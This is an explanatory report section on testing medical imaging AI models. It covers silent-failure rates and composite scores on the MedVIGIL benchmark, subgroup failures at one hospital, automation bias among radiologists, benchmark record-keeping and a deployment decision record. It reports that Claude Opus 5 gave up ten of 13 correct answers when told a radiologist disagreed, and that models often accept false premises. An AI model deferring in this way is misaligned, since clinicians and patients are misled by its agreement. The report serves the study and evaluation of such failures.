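Weighted by tier, Claude Opus 4.7's silent-failure rate is (1 × 4.2 + 2 × 19.4 + 3 × 30.9 + 5 × 23.3 + 8 × 28.4) / 19, or 25.2%, so its safety score is 74.8. Combined with its scores of 79.9 for capability and 57.3 for grounding, this gives a composite of 69.2, the highest of the 16 models but below the independent radiologist's 83.3.

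| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | All traps | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent radiologist | 0.0% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 10.5% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.2% | 19.4% | 30.9% | 23.3% | 28.4% | 22.0% | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.6% | 22.6% | 26.7% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 22.3% | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 33.9% | 68.2% | 75.6% | 68.9% | 53.0% | 44.1 |

The percentages are silent-failure rates. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite have almost equal rates over all traps, but Gemini fails on 31 of the 86 L4 traps and Claude on 20. GPT-4o's overall rate of 53% averages a low rate on harmless questions and a rate of about 70% on dangerous ones.

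The human score comes from one person, and readers can differ a lot. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three readers answered 80 questions each and scored 59%, 74% and 81%.

### Whether the composite repeats the fault of F1

The composite repeats the main fault of F1, because very different models can have the same score. A model with 90 for capability and 60 for both safety and grounding has a composite of 67.5. So does a model with 90 for safety and 60 for the other two, but the weighted silent-failure rate is 40% for the first model and 10% for the second.

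The grounding formula is also flawed because the accuracy with the relevant part hidden cancels out. The visual contrast subtracts it, and the formula adds it back. For every model tested, grounding is therefore half the sum of 50 and the accuracy with only the relevant part visible. When the relevant part was hidden, the radiologist correctly refused 86.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 only 41.7%. Jiang and colleagues call this the largest gap between the two, yet it has no effect on the composite. The formula also means that a reader who answered every probe correctly would score 90 instead of 100.

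There is still a good case for the composite. It is a harmonic mean, like F1, so a model that scores 90, 90 and 10 gets about 25 instead of the 63 an ordinary average would give. It also has explicit weights for harm, which F1 does not, and readers can change them. Jiang and colleagues tried other weights and other grounding formulas, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first every time. Its lead is small, however, and its 95% interval of 66.6 to 72.1 overlaps with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 62.8 to 68.2.

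A composite score is useful for choosing which models to examine further, but deciding whether to use a model requires a separate limit for each dangerous kind of error. A hospital that sees only a score of 69.2 cannot know that the model accepted a false premise in 21 of 74 trap questions about urgent findings.

### When a good average hides a failing group

Averages over patients can hide failures in the same way. Suppose three hospitals test a model for sorting their X-ray queues, using 500 films that show an untreated pneumothorax.

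| Hospital | Films | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 348 | 99.4% |
| B | 100 | 99 | 99.0% |
| C | 50 | 39 | 78.0% |
| All | 500 | 486 | 97.2% |

The average easily meets a limit of 95%, but hospital C has only a tenth of the films and 11 of the 14 misses. The 95% interval for hospital C runs from 64% to 88%, so chance is a poor explanation. The cause might be a different make of scanner, software that compresses the images, or sicker patients who have their X-rays taken in bed. The same calculation works for scanners, age bands or ethnic groups.

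The tester should name the groups in advance, because anyone who checks enough groups will usually find one that looks bad. If a model finds 95% of cases in each of 20 groups, and each group has 40 positive films, the chance that at least one group will score below 90% is 63%. If a group that wasn't named in advance gives a surprising result, the tester should check it on new films from that group before anyone acts on it. A small group may also have too few films to show that the model works well. A tester needs at least 29 positive films without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a model finds more than 90% of cases.

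Jiang and colleagues report accuracy by image source. Kimi-K2.5, an open model, was right on 47% of all probes. Its accuracy was 64% on probes from the SLAKE collection but only 35% on those from two chest X-ray collections. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed between 74% and 80% on every source. The questions also differ between sources, so Kimi-K2.5's gap doesn't prove it reads chest X-rays worse than other images. To isolate the effect of a hospital or scanner, the tester has to ask the same question about images from each one.

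These results don't show how the models perform for different groups of patients. *CARES* (2024), an earlier test of medical models, named unfair treatment by gender or race as a risk. A model can perform worse for one gender or race even if its average performance is the same at every hospital.

Once a model fails on a subgroup, the next step is to find out why. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines a failure on one collection of pneumothorax X-rays by comparing training stages and image resolutions. If resolution is the cause, a hospital may be able to fix the problem by giving the model higher-resolution images.

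### From test questions to conversation

MedVIGIL's traps always include the right correction among the five options. A patient's question comes without options, so the model has to think of the correction itself. But Jiang and colleagues also made the models reply with a single letter and turned off extended reasoning where they could, and a model might do better with room to explain. We can't tell from the test which effect is larger. Changing the format can make a large difference, as with MedGemma's 62-point gap between naming the odd image and choosing it from a list.

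Answer options can also give away the answer. *MedQA-MM* (2026) recommends running a test with only the options to detect such clues, then repairing the affected questions instead of deleting them, because medical questions are scarce.

Free text needs a different scoring method. *RadMatch* uses a language model to split two reports into single findings, match those that describe the same thing, and grade each difference by severity. Radiologists who checked its decisions on 60 studies agreed with 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. Corbière and colleagues used it to compare report-writing models with a fixed report that calls every image normal. Most of the CT models made a greater number of significant errors than the fixed report, because their unsupported findings outnumbered the real ones they reported correctly. A yes/no test about a few chosen findings would miss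 most of these additions.

### What people do with the answer

How much a model's answers help or harm depends on whether people act properly on the correct ones and catch the wrong ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

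Accepting a good model's wrong answers without checking them can cancel out its benefit. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 5% of bleeds and a model misses 10%. If she always accepts a correct "yes" and reads the other scans as carefully as before, together they miss 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05). If she accepts 40% of the model's wrong "no" answers without a proper look, they miss 4.3%. If she accepts more than about 47%, she would miss fewer bleeds working alone.

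People can mislead models too. Roy and colleagues took 13 yes/no questions that Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly and told it that a radiologist had found the opposite. It gave up ten of its answers. When the same false finding came from a software tool, it gave up one. The two messages also differed in format, and 13 questions are very few, but the result suggests that if a radiologist mentions her own diagnosis before asking the model to check it, the model's agreement may be very weak evidence that she is right.

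Sometimes software acts on the model's output and a person sees only the answer. Mohinta and Cardona (2026), in *Spatial Action Review*, asked a model a question about each of 541 microscope images and separately asked it to mark every mitochondrion, a structure inside cells. In 27% of the images, the answer was right but the marks covered fewer than half of the mitochondria. They also call this a silent failure, though MedVIGIL uses the term differently. Someone who checked only the answers would have passed those images on to the next step.

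A hospital should therefore test how well radiologists perform with the model before relying on this combination. Radiologists can read the same films with and without the model, some weeks apart, and the hospital can compare their final decisions.

### Keeping enough to check the result

These results are useful only if the test ran as described. Kozłowski examined the files of a benchmark as they stood on 27 July 2026. The benchmark was meant to compare two prompts on five models, with each model writing reports on 30 chest X-rays.

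| What to keep | What went wrong in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt sent with each request | All 60 requests to Claude used the same third prompt, although the files listed two |
| The image as the model received it | Four X-rays had black and white reversed |
| The exact model version and date | Nobody had recorded which versions the suppliers actually ran |
| Every raw answer, including empty ones | Only 297 of 300 requests produced a report, and the log marked two empty files as successful |
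| The text that the scoring software read | The software cut off five reports after 4,000 characters |
| A patient and case number for every score | The 30 X-rays came from 28 patients, and some comparisons matched the wrong cases |
| The files behind each published version | The public archive still had old results and model names |

Kozłowski could redo the arithmetic, but he couldn't recover the comparison between prompts because Claude had never received them. He withdrew the benchmark's claims about performance and prompts. His evidence for the Claude error is the program code, since nobody had kept the requests. No one else has checked his judgements about which claims still hold.

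Jiang and colleagues set a better example by publishing the prompt, the model versions, the image processing and every answer letter. As a simple check, a buyer can pick 20 scores at random and ask the supplier to trace each one back to the image, the prompt and the raw answer.

### A decision record

The three hospitals can now decide about their model. They also tested it on 500 films without a pneumothorax and 100 unreadable films. Refusals again count as "yes". The third column includes the end of the 95% interval that has to meet the limit.

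| Requirement | Limit | Result | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the 1,000 readable films | At least 0.90 | 0.95 (lower end 0.94) | Yes |
| Untreated pneumothoraces sent to the front | At least 95% | 97.2% (lower end just above 95%) | Yes |
| Other films sent to the front | At most 10% | 7.0% (upper end 9.6%) | Yes |
| Unreadable films refused | At least 95% | 100% (lower end 96.4%) | Yes |
| Right answers among those given with 90% confidence | 85% to 95% | 91% (both ends within the limits) | Yes |
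| Untreated pneumothoraces sent to the front at each hospital | At least 90% | A 99.4%, B 99.0%, C 78.0% (lower end 64%) | No, fails at C |

The rest of the record fits on the same page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Moves chest X-rays with a possible pneumothorax to the front of the queue. A radiologist reads every film. |
| Worst error | A missed pneumothorax, which at hospital C can wait up to four hours. |
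| Tested system | One model version with fixed wording, image processing and confidence cut-off. The hospitals keep all prompts, images and raw answers. |
| Decision | Restrict: use the model at hospitals A and B. Hospital C keeps its present queue. |
| Grounds for restricting | The failure affects one hospital, and the software can reliably tell where a film comes from. |
| Grounds for refusing altogether | The three hospitals share one queue and can't exclude C's films, or the failure affects patients whom staff can't identify beforehand. |
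| Grounds for accepting at C | The supplier fixes the problem, and the model passes on new films from C without losing its passes elsewhere. |
| Monitoring | Misses according to the radiologists' final reports, the weekly share of films sent to the front, and the waiting time for films with a pneumothorax. |
| Repeat the test if | The supplier changes the model, or a hospital changes the question wording, the image processing or a scanner. |
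| Responsible | A named radiologist, who can switch the model off. Review after six months. |

The hospitals need a fixed threshold for when to stop using the model, which could be five or more misses in a block of 100 pneumothoraces. A model that misses 1% of cases would reach that threshold in about one block in 300, while a model that misses 10% would reach it in 98% of blocks. Collecting 100 cases may take months, but the weekly share of films sent to the front can give an earlier warning. If that share suddenly falls from 9% to 3%, someone should check for a new scanner or an unannounced update before the misses add up.
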